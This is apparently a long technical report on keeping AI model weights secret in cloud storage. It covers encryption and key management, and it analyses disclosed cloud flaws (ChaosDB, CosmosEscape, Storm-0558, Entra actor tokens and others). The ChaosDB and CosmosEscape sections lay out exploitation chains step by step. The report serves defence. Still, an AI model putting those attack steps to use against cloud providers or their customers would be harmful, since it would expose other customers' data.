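If nobody is counted twice, 49 people can read the checkpoint indirectly, eight times as many as can read it directly. An audit of read permissions alone would miss all 49. The twelve engineers are the easiest to overlook because their permission, which AWS calls PassRole, applies to machines rather than storage. Tenable explains that the most powerful role someone can pass to a machine often sets the limit on what that person can do.

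Deleting the notebook's role removes the six direct readers. A service control policy that reserves the first four routes for the pipeline removes another 27 people, leaving 22. Giving the pipeline its own repository with five reviewers lowers the total to 12, and requiring two of them to approve every change prevents any reviewer from acting alone.

The two management account administrators can still change or copy the segment alone, unless their logins also require a second person. The five login system administrators are harder to restrict, because one of them could reset two reviewers' logins and approve a change as both. To prevent this, the developer can require hardware keys for the segment and have a different team register them. The count also leaves out the provider's own staff and anyone who finds a flaw in the provider's permission checks.

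## Encrypting stored checkpoints and choosing who holds the keys

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all encrypt stored files by default. In the example above, this does not stop the 49 people with an indirect route to the checkpoint, because the storage service decrypts a file for anyone whose request passes its permission checks. How much protection encryption adds to those checks depends on which program decrypts the file and who controls the key.

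### Envelope encryption

Cloud providers and developers both use envelope encryption, which has two layers of keys. A program splits the checkpoint into pieces (shards) and encrypts each shard with its own data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", each data key with a master key and stores the wrapped key next to the shard. If Sᵢ is shard number i, Dᵢ its data key and M the master key, the program stores two things:

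Cᵢ = Encrypt(Dᵢ, Sᵢ)

Wᵢ = Wrap(M, Dᵢ)

To read the shard, a program sends Wᵢ to whatever holds the master key, gets the data key back and decrypts:

Dᵢ = Unwrap(M, Wᵢ)

Sᵢ = Decrypt(Dᵢ, Cᵢ)

A 2 TB checkpoint split into 4 GB shards has 500 shards, each with its own data key, so loading it takes 500 unwrap requests. At 32 bytes each, the data keys total 16 KB. The master key can therefore stay inside one well-guarded device that processes only the data keys, while other machines handle the checkpoint itself. To change the master key, a developer only has to rewrap the 500 data keys, without re-encrypting the checkpoint.

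The developer could also use a single data key for all 500 shards and unwrap it once. Separate keys do little to stop a thief, since permission to unwrap one normally covers the rest, but they make the theft more visible because each full load leaves 500 entries in the key service's log.

### The size limit on a message

The usual algorithm for encrypting the shards is AES-GCM, which hides the data and also detects changes to it. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB. A 4 GB shard is about a seventeenth of that. The whole checkpoint is about 29 times the limit, so a program that encrypts it with AES-GCM has to split it into at least 30 pieces.

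The limit comes from a 32-bit counter. AES-GCM combines each 16-byte block of data with a mask computed from the key and the counter. After about 4.3 billion blocks, the counter would start again and produce the same masks. Anyone who finds two blocks with the same mask can cancel it out and learn how the blocks differ. NIST is revising the standard and has proposed a variant with larger blocks, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) came out before any draft existed, so the 2007 limit still applies.

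Masks can also repeat between messages. Each message has an initialization vector, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. Dworkin calls this rule almost as important as keeping the key secret, because a single repeat may let an attacker forge messages. A training job could break the rule by using one data key for every hourly checkpoint and restarting its vector count at zero after a crash. Creating a new data key for every shard of every checkpoint avoids the problem.

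AES-GCM can also authenticate a label without encrypting it. If the label contains the checkpoint's name and the shard's number, decryption fails when someone swaps in a shard from an older checkpoint.

### Keys inside the provider's systems

With provider-managed keys, the provider creates the master key and its storage service uses it automatically. Anyone with permission to read the file gets the decrypted weights, and the provider has everything it needs to decrypt them itself. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive from the data centre, but not if someone steals a login with read access.

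With customer-managed keys, the developer decides who may use the master key and can disable it. A Microsoft blog post on Azure's Belgian region introduces this option as "You Hold the Keys", but the keys it describes are kept in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's own key service.

Suppose a thief has the login of an engineer who may read checkpoints on AWS:

1. The thief requests a shard from S3 with the engineer's credentials.
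2. S3 checks that the engineer may read the file.
3. S3 sends the wrapped data key to AWS's key service, KMS, on the engineer's behalf.
4. KMS checks that the engineer may use the master key, unwraps the data key and returns it to S3.
5. S3 decrypts the shard and sends it to the thief.

A customer-managed key does not stop an attacker whose request the storage service accepts as authorised, because the service decrypts the weights and the attacker never has to handle the key. It also does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the service, as researchers did when they obtained other customers' database keys in ChaosDB.

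A customer-managed key does help against a thief who has rights over storage but not over the key. On AWS, a storage administrator can open the bucket to an outside account, but that account's request fails at step 4 if the key's policy allows only the loading machines to decrypt. This second check is weaker on Azure, where, according to Microsoft's guidance on key controls, a cloud service usually uses its own identity to get access to the key. The key service then checks whether the storage service may use the key, so an engineer needs only permission to read the file.

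Dedicated or managed hardware security modules (HSMs) give the master key more protection. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs operations with them, so programs can use a key without being able to copy it. AWS also keeps ordinary KMS keys in HSMs, but runs those devices itself. A dedicated service gives a customer its own devices, or an isolated part of them, and more control over who may administer them.

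Azure's version is Managed HSM. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, no Microsoft operator can read the keys, even with physical access to the host. To restore a module from backup, the developer needs a "security domain", a file that only the developer can decrypt. Decrypting it takes several private keys, which different people hold offline. Owning the Azure subscription doesn't by itself give someone control of the module. A Global Administrator of the company directory can't extract keys, but can change who may use them.

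These measures mainly protect against someone who tries to copy the master key, such as a provider operator or a technician with access to the device. Microsoft treats copying a key and misusing the key service as separate attacks. Anyone allowed to call the unwrap function can use it to recover a wrapped data key and decrypt the data, while the master key stays in the HSM. These measures therefore don't stop an attacker who has stolen a login with read permission.

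### External key managers

An external key manager keeps the master key outside the provider's systems, and the provider's key service must contact it for every unwrap. All three clouds now offer this, but their implementations differ.

AWS (2022) launched External Key Store in November 2022. When S3 needs a data key, KMS sends a request to a proxy, a program that the developer runs. The proxy passes it to the developer's key manager, which can be an HSM in the developer's own building. AWS's *External key stores* describes a double encryption of each data key, which adds an inner layer with a key A that AWS holds:

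Wᵢ = Encrypt(X, Encrypt(A, Dᵢ))

The external key manager uses its key to remove the outer layer of encryption from the data key and returns the result to KMS, which removes the inner layer. Neither AWS nor the developer can unwrap a data key alone, and anyone who intercepts the proxy's response gets a key that is still encrypted.

Google Cloud combines its External Key Manager with Key Access Justifications, which it announced in 2019. Valente (2019) presented it in *Key Access Justifications* as a way for customers to control access to their data. Google attaches a reason code to each request for the key, and the customer's policy uses the code to approve or deny the request. These requests move data from storage into use, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Key Access Justifications*. A developer can therefore approve its own reads and deny those that Google's staff start.

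Google's key service usually enforces the policy. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* says that with some partners, only the external key manager enforces it. That arrangement is better for a developer who distrusts the provider. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* names Fortanix and Thales as the partners that support the codes. As of September 2025, Google Cloud offered these policies only in certain packages of restrictions for regulated or "sovereign" customers, and enforcement by an external key manager only in some of the sovereign packages.

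The codes have two weaknesses as protection for weights. First, requests from a thief with a stolen login will probably carry the code for customer-initiated access, which the developer has to approve for its own machines to work. Second, Google assigns the codes, so a policy that relies on them also relies on Google to label its own requests honestly.

Azure's equivalent is the newest. Microsoft opened a public preview in July 2026, and *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reported its general availability in October. Managed HSM forwards each request to the developer's hardware through a proxy that the developer or a partner operates, and the external key never enters Microsoft's systems.

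In all three designs, the external key manager only partly protects weights from the provider, because the provider's key service can send an unwrap request at any time while the connection is open. Microsoft explains that the proxy can check that a request came from the provider's key service, but not necessarily whether the original caller was authorised. Even if the request includes the caller's identity, the proxy cannot independently confirm it. Microsoft wrote this before Azure had an external option and was arguing for Managed HSM instead, but the limitation follows from the design and applies equally to Microsoft's new product.

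A provider could therefore try to disguise its requests as normal ones to decrypt a stored checkpoint. It would still need up to 500 requests, and they would appear in a log it cannot edit. If nobody was loading a model at the time, the developer would have good reason to disconnect the key manager. After that, a provider under a legal order could hand over the encrypted files but could not decrypt them, unless it had kept the data keys or a decrypted copy.

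### Client-side encryption

In client-side encryption, the developer's own software encrypts each shard before uploading it. The storage service receives only Cᵢ and Wᵢ and has no key for either. To load the model, a program in the weight segment downloads the encrypted shards, calls the key manager to unwrap the 500 data keys, and decrypts the shards in its own memory.

A thief with permission to read the bucket now gets 2 TB of encrypted data, as does someone who exploits a flaw in the storage service or a provider operator who copies the files. If an administrator sets up replication to another account, the copied shards are encrypted too. None of these people can get the unencrypted weights from the storage service, even if it accepts their requests as fully authorised.

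Anyone who can read the encrypted checkpoints would also need permission to unwrap the data keys, so the developer should grant that permission to far fewer people and programs. The six researchers with the notebook role and the four storage administrators would get nothing useful as long as they cannot unwrap the keys. The twelve engineers who can start a machine with the loading role and the eight on-call staff who can run commands on a loading machine could still get the weights, because that role needs both permissions.

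Client-side encryption works with any of the key stores above. AWS's Encryption SDK, a library for this, can use KMS keys, including those in an external key store. If the master key is an ordinary KMS key, AWS's systems hold both the encrypted shards and the means to unwrap their data keys. AWS as a company could combine them, although a lone operator would need access to two separate services. To prevent this for stored weights, the developer can run its own key manager outside the cloud and have the loading program contact it directly.

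| Arrangement | Who can get decrypted weights from storage | Main adversary it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | Anyone with read permission; the provider | A thief with a stolen drive |
| Customer-managed keys | Anyone whose request passes the storage and key checks; the provider | A thief with storage rights but no key rights, mainly on AWS |
| Dedicated or managed HSM | The same callers; the provider through its services | An operator trying to copy the master key |
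| External key manager | The same callers while the connection is open | A provider acting after the developer disconnects |
| Client-side encryption, with keys outside the cloud | Nobody; a program must also unwrap the data keys | Bucket readers, other customers exploiting storage flaws, and the provider while the weights are only in storage |

Client-side encryption takes more work because the developer's programmers have to follow the AES-GCM rules themselves. Managed services that load models straight from a bucket also can't read the encrypted files. Decrypting data as it arrives at 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB per second) should keep a handful of modern processor cores busy.

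Client-side encryption is probably worth the extra work for checkpoints, because few programs need to read them and the owner cannot recall a stolen copy. Customer-managed keys are more practical for disks and logs, which the provider's services have to read and write constantly. If a loading program saves decrypted shards to a local disk, the weights are again exposed to disk snapshots, so the program should keep the shards in memory or encrypt the cache as well.

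### Revocation and its delays

A developer who discovers a theft in progress can disable the master key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* says that new requests to use the key fail almost immediately. But data keys that a program has already unwrapped keep working, because the program no longer needs the master key.

An attached disk can stay readable long after the developer disables its master key. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, when a machine attaches an encrypted disk, the machine service, EC2, sends the wrapped data key to KMS and gets the data key back. EC2 keeps the data key in the memory of AWS's Nitro hardware and uses it for every read and write. AWS removes the data key only when someone detaches the disk. While the master key is disabled, attempts to attach the disk again fail. A loading machine can run for months, so an intruder on it could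 read the disk for months after the revocation.

External key stores have the same weakness on a smaller scale. AWS notes that some services briefly cache data keys, which keep working until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. To cut off access quickly, the developer should disable the key, detach the disks and stop the machines. A revocation drill can measure how long this takes.

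Revocation does not help if the thief has kept the data keys. All 500 keys fit in 16 KB, which can leave the segment in 26 seconds even under the 5 kbit/s egress limit, at which the full checkpoint would take a century. With those keys and a copy of the encrypted shards, the thief can decrypt the weights anywhere and at any time. The bucket therefore still needs a network boundary, even though its files are encrypted. If the developer suspects that the data keys have leaked but the shards have not, it can re-encrypt the checkpoint with new data keys and delete the old files.

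Many security policies require yearly key rotation, but rotating a key does not revoke anyone's access. AWS keeps every earlier version of a rotated key so that old files stay readable, and says that rotation adds no security benefit.

A developer can make old checkpoints unreadable by permanently destroying their keys. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for a month leaves about 720, possibly with replicas and backups that nobody has listed. If each checkpoint has its own master key, deleting that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including the forgotten ones. This works only if no data keys or decrypted copies survive.

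### Outages, added delay and lost keys

Loading and saving weights both depend on the external key manager. If it fails, models already in memory keep running, but a machine that restarts can't load its weights. The failure also affects saving, because AWS has to contact the external manager when it creates a data key. A training job that saves a 10 TB checkpoint every hour needs 2,500 data keys for each save. If the key manager is unreachable for six hours and a machine then crashes, the job could lose six hours of work on thousands of accelerators. Client-side software can reduce the risk by creating data keys in advance, but this leaves more unwrapped keys to protect.

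The providers don't accept responsibility for these outages. Microsoft's service guarantee ends where Managed HSM calls the developer's proxy, and AWS makes the customer responsible for the availability and speed of key operations.

The added delay is modest for one model. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its systems and the key manager. At 35 milliseconds each, the loading program's 500 requests would take 17.5 seconds if made one after another, compared with 160 seconds to transfer the checkpoint. The program can shorten this delay by making many requests at once. HSM maker Securosys says a request from Azure times out if its proxy does not answer within 250 milliseconds.

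A mass restart is harder. If 200 copies of the model restart together after a power cut, they need 100,000 unwraps. A key manager that handles 500 a second would take more than three minutes, and queued requests could time out and be retried. Developers should size the system for this case.

AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores* says that these keys cannot be multi-Region keys, so a developer who serves a model from several regions needs a separate key in each. With client-side encryption, moving a checkpoint to another region then means copying the encrypted shards and rewrapping 500 data keys.

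If the developer loses or deletes the external master key, the checkpoint is permanently unreadable, even though all 2 TB are still in storage. Losing this 32-byte key could mean losing a model that cost $78 million to train. AWS's double encryption adds a second way to lose the checkpoint, because the external key alone cannot recover the data once someone has deleted the KMS key. The developer needs backups of the external key in at least two places, and it should divide the means of restoring them among several people so that no one can do it alone.

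The proxy also needs protection, because it can use the keys without a person present. Microsoft says cloud services use the key too often for anyone to approve each unwrap with a smart card. An intruder who takes over the proxy may be able to send requests directly to the HSM.

AWS advises against external keys for most workloads because it expects the risks to availability and speed to outweigh the security benefits, and Microsoft recommends its version only where a law or contract requires one. This advice is sensible for an ordinary database, but a developer worried about the provider itself has more reason to keep the master key elsewhere. Such a key is more useful with client-side encryption, because the storage service never receives the data keys.

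### Decryption for use

The accelerators need unencrypted weights to run the model, so the loading program has to decrypt them. The data keys and the decrypted weights are then in the memory of rented machines. An intruder with full control of the loading machine can copy them. Without further protection, the provider can also copy them by using its hypervisor to read the machine's memory.

Client-side encryption protects a checkpoint from the provider only while no machine on that cloud is using it. This covers most of a developer's archive, including retired models, but not a model that serves customers continuously. A key manager can withhold data keys until it receives an attestation, a signed hardware report of what a machine is running, but the protection then depends on that hardware.

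## Flaws that let one cloud customer reach another's data

Permissions, network rules and customer-managed keys all rely on the provider's software to tell its customers apart. A cross-tenant flaw is a defect that lets one cloud customer reach another's data or resources, even if the victim has configured everything correctly. Researchers at Wiz found two well-documented examples, ChaosDB and CosmosEscape, in Azure Cosmos DB, a database service that Microsoft runs for many customers at once.

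### ChaosDB

Every Cosmos DB account has a primary key, a password that lets its holder read, change and delete everything in the account's databases. In 2021 the service also included a notebook, a web page where customers could write and run short programs to explore their data. In Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik describe how they started from a notebook in their own account and obtained other customers' primary keys:

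1. The notebook ran in a container, a walled-off package of software that shares a computer with other programs. Most code there had limited rights, but anything in the programming language C# ran as root, the user with full rights. The researchers used this to take over the container.

2. Firewall rules barred the container from certain network addresses. Microsoft had put the rules inside the container, so the researchers, who now had root rights, simply deleted them.

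3. One of the forbidden addresses led to a service that gives a virtual machine information about itself. The answer described a Windows machine in somebody else's subscription, although the notebook ran Linux. The researchers realised that they were looking at the host underneath their container, apparently in a shared environment.

4. Another address led to WireServer, which supplies Azure's virtual machines with settings and certificates. A program that asks for certificates has to identify itself with one of its own, but WireServer accepted one that the researchers had made up. They expected a single pair of keys and received 25 Microsoft certificates with their private keys.

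5. One certificate opened the management software for the regional cluster, the group of machines that ran the service. The software listed more than 500 customer instances with their primary keys in encrypted form, and another of the 25 certificates decrypted those keys.

6. The researchers then scanned Microsoft's network and found more than 100 such management endpoints that anyone could reach from the internet. The certificate worked there too, so an attacker could have kept this access without the notebook.

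Microsoft could have stopped the attack at several points. For example, a firewall outside the container would have blocked the researchers from reaching WireServer even after they gained root access.

Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August 2021. Microsoft switched the notebook feature off within 48 hours and later confirmed that the flaw affected several thousand customers. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, Microsoft warned more than 30 percent of all Cosmos DB customers and advised them to replace their keys. Wiz thought more customers had been exposed, because the flaw had existed for months and Microsoft had notified only those exposed during about a week of research. Microsoft concluded in its *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that neither outsiders nor the researchers had accessed customer data through the flaw. Wiz said it did not know whether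 anyone else had exploited it.

### CosmosEscape

Four years later a larger Wiz team attacked the same service, Cosmos DB, through Gremlin, one of its query languages, which is meant for data about connections. An odd error message led the team to suspect that Microsoft had written its own Gremlin engine. The engine turned each query into program code and ran it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have allowed only database operations. But the sandbox did not fully block reflection, a feature that lets a running program find and call other code. By querying their own database, the researchers could read and write files on Microsoft's server, and then run any program they liked.

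The server was a gateway that ran queries for many customers but held none of their databases. To answer a query, it obtained the account's primary key and connected to the database as any client would. Wiz found that the gateway obtained primary keys with a single signing key, which worked for every Cosmos DB account, in every region and for every query language. Anyone with the signing key could request primary keys through publicly accessible endpoints.

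The signing key also gave access to the Config Store, a directory of all the accounts in a region, with their owners' identifiers and network settings. An attacker could have looked up one AI developer there and taken over only that developer's databases. Microsoft's own services were also exposed, because Teams, Copilot and the login system Entra ID keep data in Cosmos DB.

Wiz reported CosmosEscape to Microsoft on 20 November 2025, and two days later Microsoft deployed a hot fix that blocked the attack route through Gremlin. Microsoft took until July 2026 to replace the underlying design, including the shared signing key. Wiz disclosed the flaw on 30 July, so for eight months customers choosing a database had no public warning that one key had given access to every account.

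### Testing the protections against both flaws

Developers would not keep a checkpoint in Cosmos DB, because the service limits each item to 2 MB and a 2 TB checkpoint would need a million of them. But the same mistakes could occur in a storage service.

A private endpoint, with public access switched off, would probably have protected the data from ChaosDB. Wiz explained that the primary key could leak whatever the account's network settings were, but nobody could use it remotely if the database wasn't reachable from the internet. Microsoft also told customers that a firewall or virtual network gave them extra protection. But the researchers could also run code in other customers' notebooks, so a developer who had let a notebook through the firewall might still have lost the data.

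The same settings would not have stopped CosmosEscape, because the compromised gateway was the program that enforced them. The researchers could also write to the Config Store, which suggested that an attacker could change an account's network settings there.

A customer-managed encryption key would not have protected the data from either flaw, because the database decrypts its contents for anyone with a valid primary key. The developer could disable the encryption key after learning of an attack, but in both cases Microsoft learned of the problem from Wiz, and customers learned of it later.

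Client-side encryption would have kept the weights secret both times, as long as the notebook had no permission to unwrap the data keys. Both flaws also allowed writing. An altered shard would have failed to decrypt, but an attacker could have deleted the checkpoint, so the developer would still have needed a copy elsewhere.

After ChaosDB, CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, also suggested in *Microsoft - Cosmos DB Vulnerability* (2021) that customers switch to role-based access, which relies on the company's login system, and disable the primary keys completely. A stolen primary key would then be useless. It is unclear whether this would have stopped CosmosEscape, where the attacker controlled part of the software that handles requests.

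### Failures in the login system

Role-based access shifts trust to another shared system, the provider's login system. This system signs tokens, short-lived digital passes that cloud services use to recognise people and programs. Anyone who can produce valid tokens can impersonate other customers, even if the storage service has no flaws.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, broke into Microsoft customers' email in May and June 2023 using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was only for consumer accounts, but a mistake in Microsoft's software meant that business email also accepted tokens signed with it. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and those of more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000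 emails from the US State Department alone. The group could have opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process led to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, which used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft examined 46 theories about how the group got the key, but still did not know when the Board finished its work in March 2024.

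According to the public record, Storm-0558 accessed mailboxes but not Azure storage. However, when the group broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, it was looking for documents about Azure's management and identity systems. If attackers could forge storage tokens with a similar key, a private endpoint could still refuse their requests from outside the customer's network. With a forged administrator token, they could change the network settings first. A customer-managed key would not protect the data, but client-side encryption would if the key manager did not accept tokens from the same login system.

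A flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-55241, offered a route to Azure resources. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found it and explains it in *One Token to rule them all*. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for a user when they called each other. An old interface to Entra ID, the system that holds companies' user directories, did not properly check which company's tenancy an actor token came from. When Mollema obtained a token in a test tenancy and attached the identifiers of a different tenancy and one of its users, the interface treated his request as that user's.

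An attacker would have needed the tenancy's identifier, which is public, and a user's, which they could have guessed in minutes to hours because Microsoft assigned user identifiers in sequence. Acting as that ordinary user, the attacker could then have listed the company's Global Administrators and impersonated one of them to take over the subscription that holds the weights.

Actor tokens worked for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. Companies could not block them either, because the tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the feature companies use to restrict logins. Neither issuing a token nor using it to read the directory left a log entry. Changing the directory usually did, but the entry looked like the work of a real administrator unless someone knew what to search for. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Mollema reported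 it on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix three days later. Microsoft detected no abuse.

Private endpoints and customer-managed keys would not have protected a checkpoint on Azure from this attacker, who could reopen public access and grant themselves permission to read the files. Client-side encryption would also have failed if the master key had been in Azure Key Vault, since the attacker could grant themselves the right to unwrap data keys. If the master key had been in a key manager outside Azure with its own logins, the stored shards would have stayed unreadable. A model in use would still have been exposed, because an administrator can run commands on the machine that loads it.

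Keeping the weights on AWS or Google Cloud would not necessarily have helped. Many companies use Entra ID to log their employees in to other clouds, and Mollema notes that an attacker could have created new accounts and signed in to outside applications connected to the victim's directory. A second Entra directory for the weight segment would have had the same flaw. The developer would have needed segment logins that did not depend on Entra ID.

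### Services that hold credentials for other services

Azure API Management is a gateway that checks and routes requests to a company's services. An AI developer might put it between its customers and a model. The gateway often stores credentials for the systems behind it, and in November 2026 attackers exploited a flaw to steal those credentials.

Microsoft identified the flaw in Azure API Management on 18 November and closed it the next day. Zorz (2026), in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*, names the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi among the victims. Norway's National Security Authority told everyone who used the product to assume their secrets had leaked and to replace them, because Microsoft's fix did not cancel stolen credentials. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were affected, according to The Hacker News'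 *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026).

Unlike in CosmosEscape, the customer's own settings affected their exposure to this flaw. The flaw was in the older "classic" versions of the product. According to Microsoft, it exposed customers who had not set up the recommended network integration or who stored secrets in the gateway instead of Key Vault.

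Attackers may also be able to reach Key Vault through the services that connect to it. An advisory from ADGM (2025), the authority that runs Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, describes a flaw in Azure API Connections, which store links from Azure workflows to other services. Customers around the world shared one API Management instance for these links. Someone who could edit a single connection in any tenancy could use another customer's connections, apparently by putting "../", the notation for moving up one folder, into a request. The attacker could then get full access to the secrets, certificates and encryption keys in that customer's vaults. ADGM warned that variants of the notation might still get past the fix.

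Microsoft has released much less information about a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building and running AI applications. A function lacked authentication, so an unauthorised attacker could connect over the network and gain extra rights. Microsoft rated the flaw 10 out of 10 in September 2026. It had also just fixed serious flaws in Cosmos DB and in Azure's PostgreSQL database service. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that nobody is known to have exploited the Foundry flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft's one-sentence description does not specify whether an attacker could have reached other customers' models, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a private endpoint or client-side encryption would have helped.

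### AWS and Google Cloud

AWS has had comparable flaws. In January 2022 Orca Security disclosed Superglue, a flaw in AWS Glue, a service that moves and reshapes data. Orca's researchers obtained the Glue service's own credentials and exploited a second flaw to gain more permissions. They could then assume the roles that other customers had created for Glue. These roles often have permission to read the customer's storage buckets, so Superglue came closer to exposing object storage than either Cosmos DB flaw did.

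Later that year Datadog found a flaw in AWS AppSync, a service that connects applications to data. AppSync was supposed to check that a role belonged to the caller's own account, but it skipped the check if the caller changed the capitalization of a parameter's name. An attacker could therefore make AppSync use a role in another company's account. AWS fixed both flaws and said it had found no activity related to them, except the researchers' own, in logs going back to the launch of each service.

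In 2024 Tenable described a flaw in Google's Cloud Composer, a tool for scheduling data jobs. When Composer installed one of Google's internal software packages, it also searched the public package index, where nobody had registered the package's name. Anyone who uploaded a package under that name might have had their code installed on many customers' Composer machines. Google fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

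State hackers have also broken into Google. Google's analysts linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, which compromised Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. However, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large cloud providers already had controls in their login systems that could have blocked or detected the 2023 intrusion, while Microsoft did not.

The table assumes that the affected service either held the checkpoint or had a credential that could read it. For API Connections, it assumes that the attacker reached the vault with the master key.

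| Flaw | Private endpoint, public access off | Customer-managed key | Client-side encryption, keys outside the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | Probably protects | Fails | Protects |
| CosmosEscape | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| Entra ID actor tokens | Fails | Fails | Protects stored copies only |
| API Management | Protects, unless the stolen credential can change settings | Fails | Protects, unless the stolen secrets can unwrap data keys |
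| API Connections | Fails if the vault admits the connection | Fails | Protects |
| AWS Glue | Protects if the bucket accepts only the segment's endpoint | Fails if the Glue role may use the key | Protects |

### How much the disclosed cases prove

These cases do not show how often cross-tenant flaws occur or which cloud has the most. According to the Board, providers do not always publish flaws that require no action from customers, which makes it hard for customers to judge their risk. In 2021 Wiz gave ChaosDB a name and a website because cloud flaws did not receive official CVE numbers. Microsoft now issues CVE numbers for some flaws it has already fixed on its own servers, so a longer list for Azure may partly reflect better reporting.

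Researchers also choose which services to examine. Cosmos DB had publicly known flaws in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, either because the service may be unusually weak or because people who already understand it may keep going back. Wiz sells cloud security products and benefits from publicity about such flaws, although Microsoft confirmed both of its Cosmos DB findings.

The flaws also differ greatly in severity, so a tally that counts the 2022 flaw and CosmosEscape equally is a poor measure of risk. The 2022 flaw was again in the notebook feature, and Microsoft fixed it two days after hearing of it (Microsoft, 2022). To exploit it, an attacker had to know a random 128-bit number that identified someone's session, and sessions lasted at most an hour. Even at a billion guesses a second, the chance of finding a particular session's number in an hour would be about 1 in 10²⁶.

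Outside researchers found most of these flaws, and the providers usually reported no misuse. The strength of those reports depends on the logs. For CosmosEscape, Microsoft extensively reviewed its access logs and found only Wiz's tests. AWS's statements are stronger because they cover each service since its launch. Microsoft's statement about actor tokens is harder to assess because the old interface gave customers no record of individual requests.

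The Storm-0558 case is another reason for caution. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of its signing key, involving a file left by a crashed system. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct the public post until March 2024, after repeated questions. Some British victims also lacked the premium log, which made it harder for British investigators to verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

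Between 2023 and 2025, at least three flaws each offered a way into nearly every customer account on a major Microsoft service: Storm-0558's stolen key, actor tokens and CosmosEscape. Attackers used at least the stolen key. A developer who wants to keep weights secret for five years should expect another such flaw in that time. Flaws are also getting easier to find. An early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, helped to find CosmosEscape, and attackers can build similar tools.

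Model checkpoints are usually kept in object storage, and none of the Azure flaws described here opened every customer's object storage directly. An attacker would more likely reach the checkpoints through a connected service. For example, a notebook may have a role that can read the storage bucket, and a compromised login system can give an attacker an engineer's access rights.

A database that only keeps track of models can also be dangerous. If the loading program looks up which file to load in a Cosmos DB table, an attacker with write access could point the entry to their own file, provided the segment's rules let the program fetch it. If the file is in a checkpoint format that can contain code that runs on loading, as some can, the attacker's code would run inside the segment, on a machine with permission to unwrap the real data keys. The developer can prevent this by using a format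 that contains only numbers and having the loading program reject any file without the developer's valid signature.

### Choosing services for the segment

Wiz has a framework called PEACH for judging how well a service keeps its customers apart. The letters stand for privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. Wiz's *Case Study* applies it to ChaosDB, where each notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine. That looked like strong isolation, but Wiz found a gap under all five headings:

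| Factor | Question for a service | Gap in ChaosDB |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Can the part that runs one customer's requests use rights over other customers? | The customer's machine could get a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | Does each customer's data have its own key? | One shared key protected all the customers' access keys |
| Authentication | Do internal services check who is calling? | The management server accepted a made-up certificate |
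| Connectivity | Can a customer's code reach internal systems? | The only firewall was inside the container |
| Hygiene | Are there stray secrets within reach? | The customer could get unrelated certificates and keys |

The same questions show what went wrong in CosmosEscape. The gateway ran customers' queries while holding credentials that led to a key for every account, and the key worked through public endpoints. Wiz advises providers to put at least one strong barrier around anything a customer can run, and to treat everything inside the barrier as hostile. Privileged credentials are easier to keep out when there is less inside the barrier.

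A customer can rarely answer the five questions, because providers publish little about how their services work inside. It is easier to find out whether a service runs programs or complicated queries from many customers on shared machines, and whether it holds a credential that works inside the weight segment. If it does either, the customer should keep the service out of the segment unless the segment cannot work without it.

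The segment needs object storage, virtual machines, a key service, a log store and name resolution. Object storage is an enormous shared system, but its basic interface only lets a program read or write a named file, which gives an attacker much less to exploit than a query language does. Virtual machines from different customers can run on the same physical host, separated by a hypervisor, so the developer should pay for hosts that no other customer uses.

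Managed databases, hosted notebooks, workflow connectors, and data-moving services such as Glue and Data Factory should all stay outside the segment. If the loading program needs a list of models, it can read a signed file in the checkpoint bucket, or the developer can run a small database on a virtual machine in the segment. A developer who runs the database has to install security updates that Microsoft or AWS would otherwise handle, but a flaw in it is useful only to someone who can already reach the segment's network.

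A model-hosting platform such as Foundry is a harder choice because it can save a small team a lot of work. A developer that uses one has to trust the provider to keep customers apart everywhere the platform handles the weights. This hardly matters for weights that anyone can already download, but a developer with a secret model worth tens of millions of dollars should run its own serving software on its own virtual machines.

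The gateway that receives customers' requests can stay outside the segment, with a credential that only lets it send prompts to the model. An attacker who steals that credential may be able to use the model at the developer's expense, but cannot read the checkpoint with it.

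## Flaws in the machines that cloud customers share

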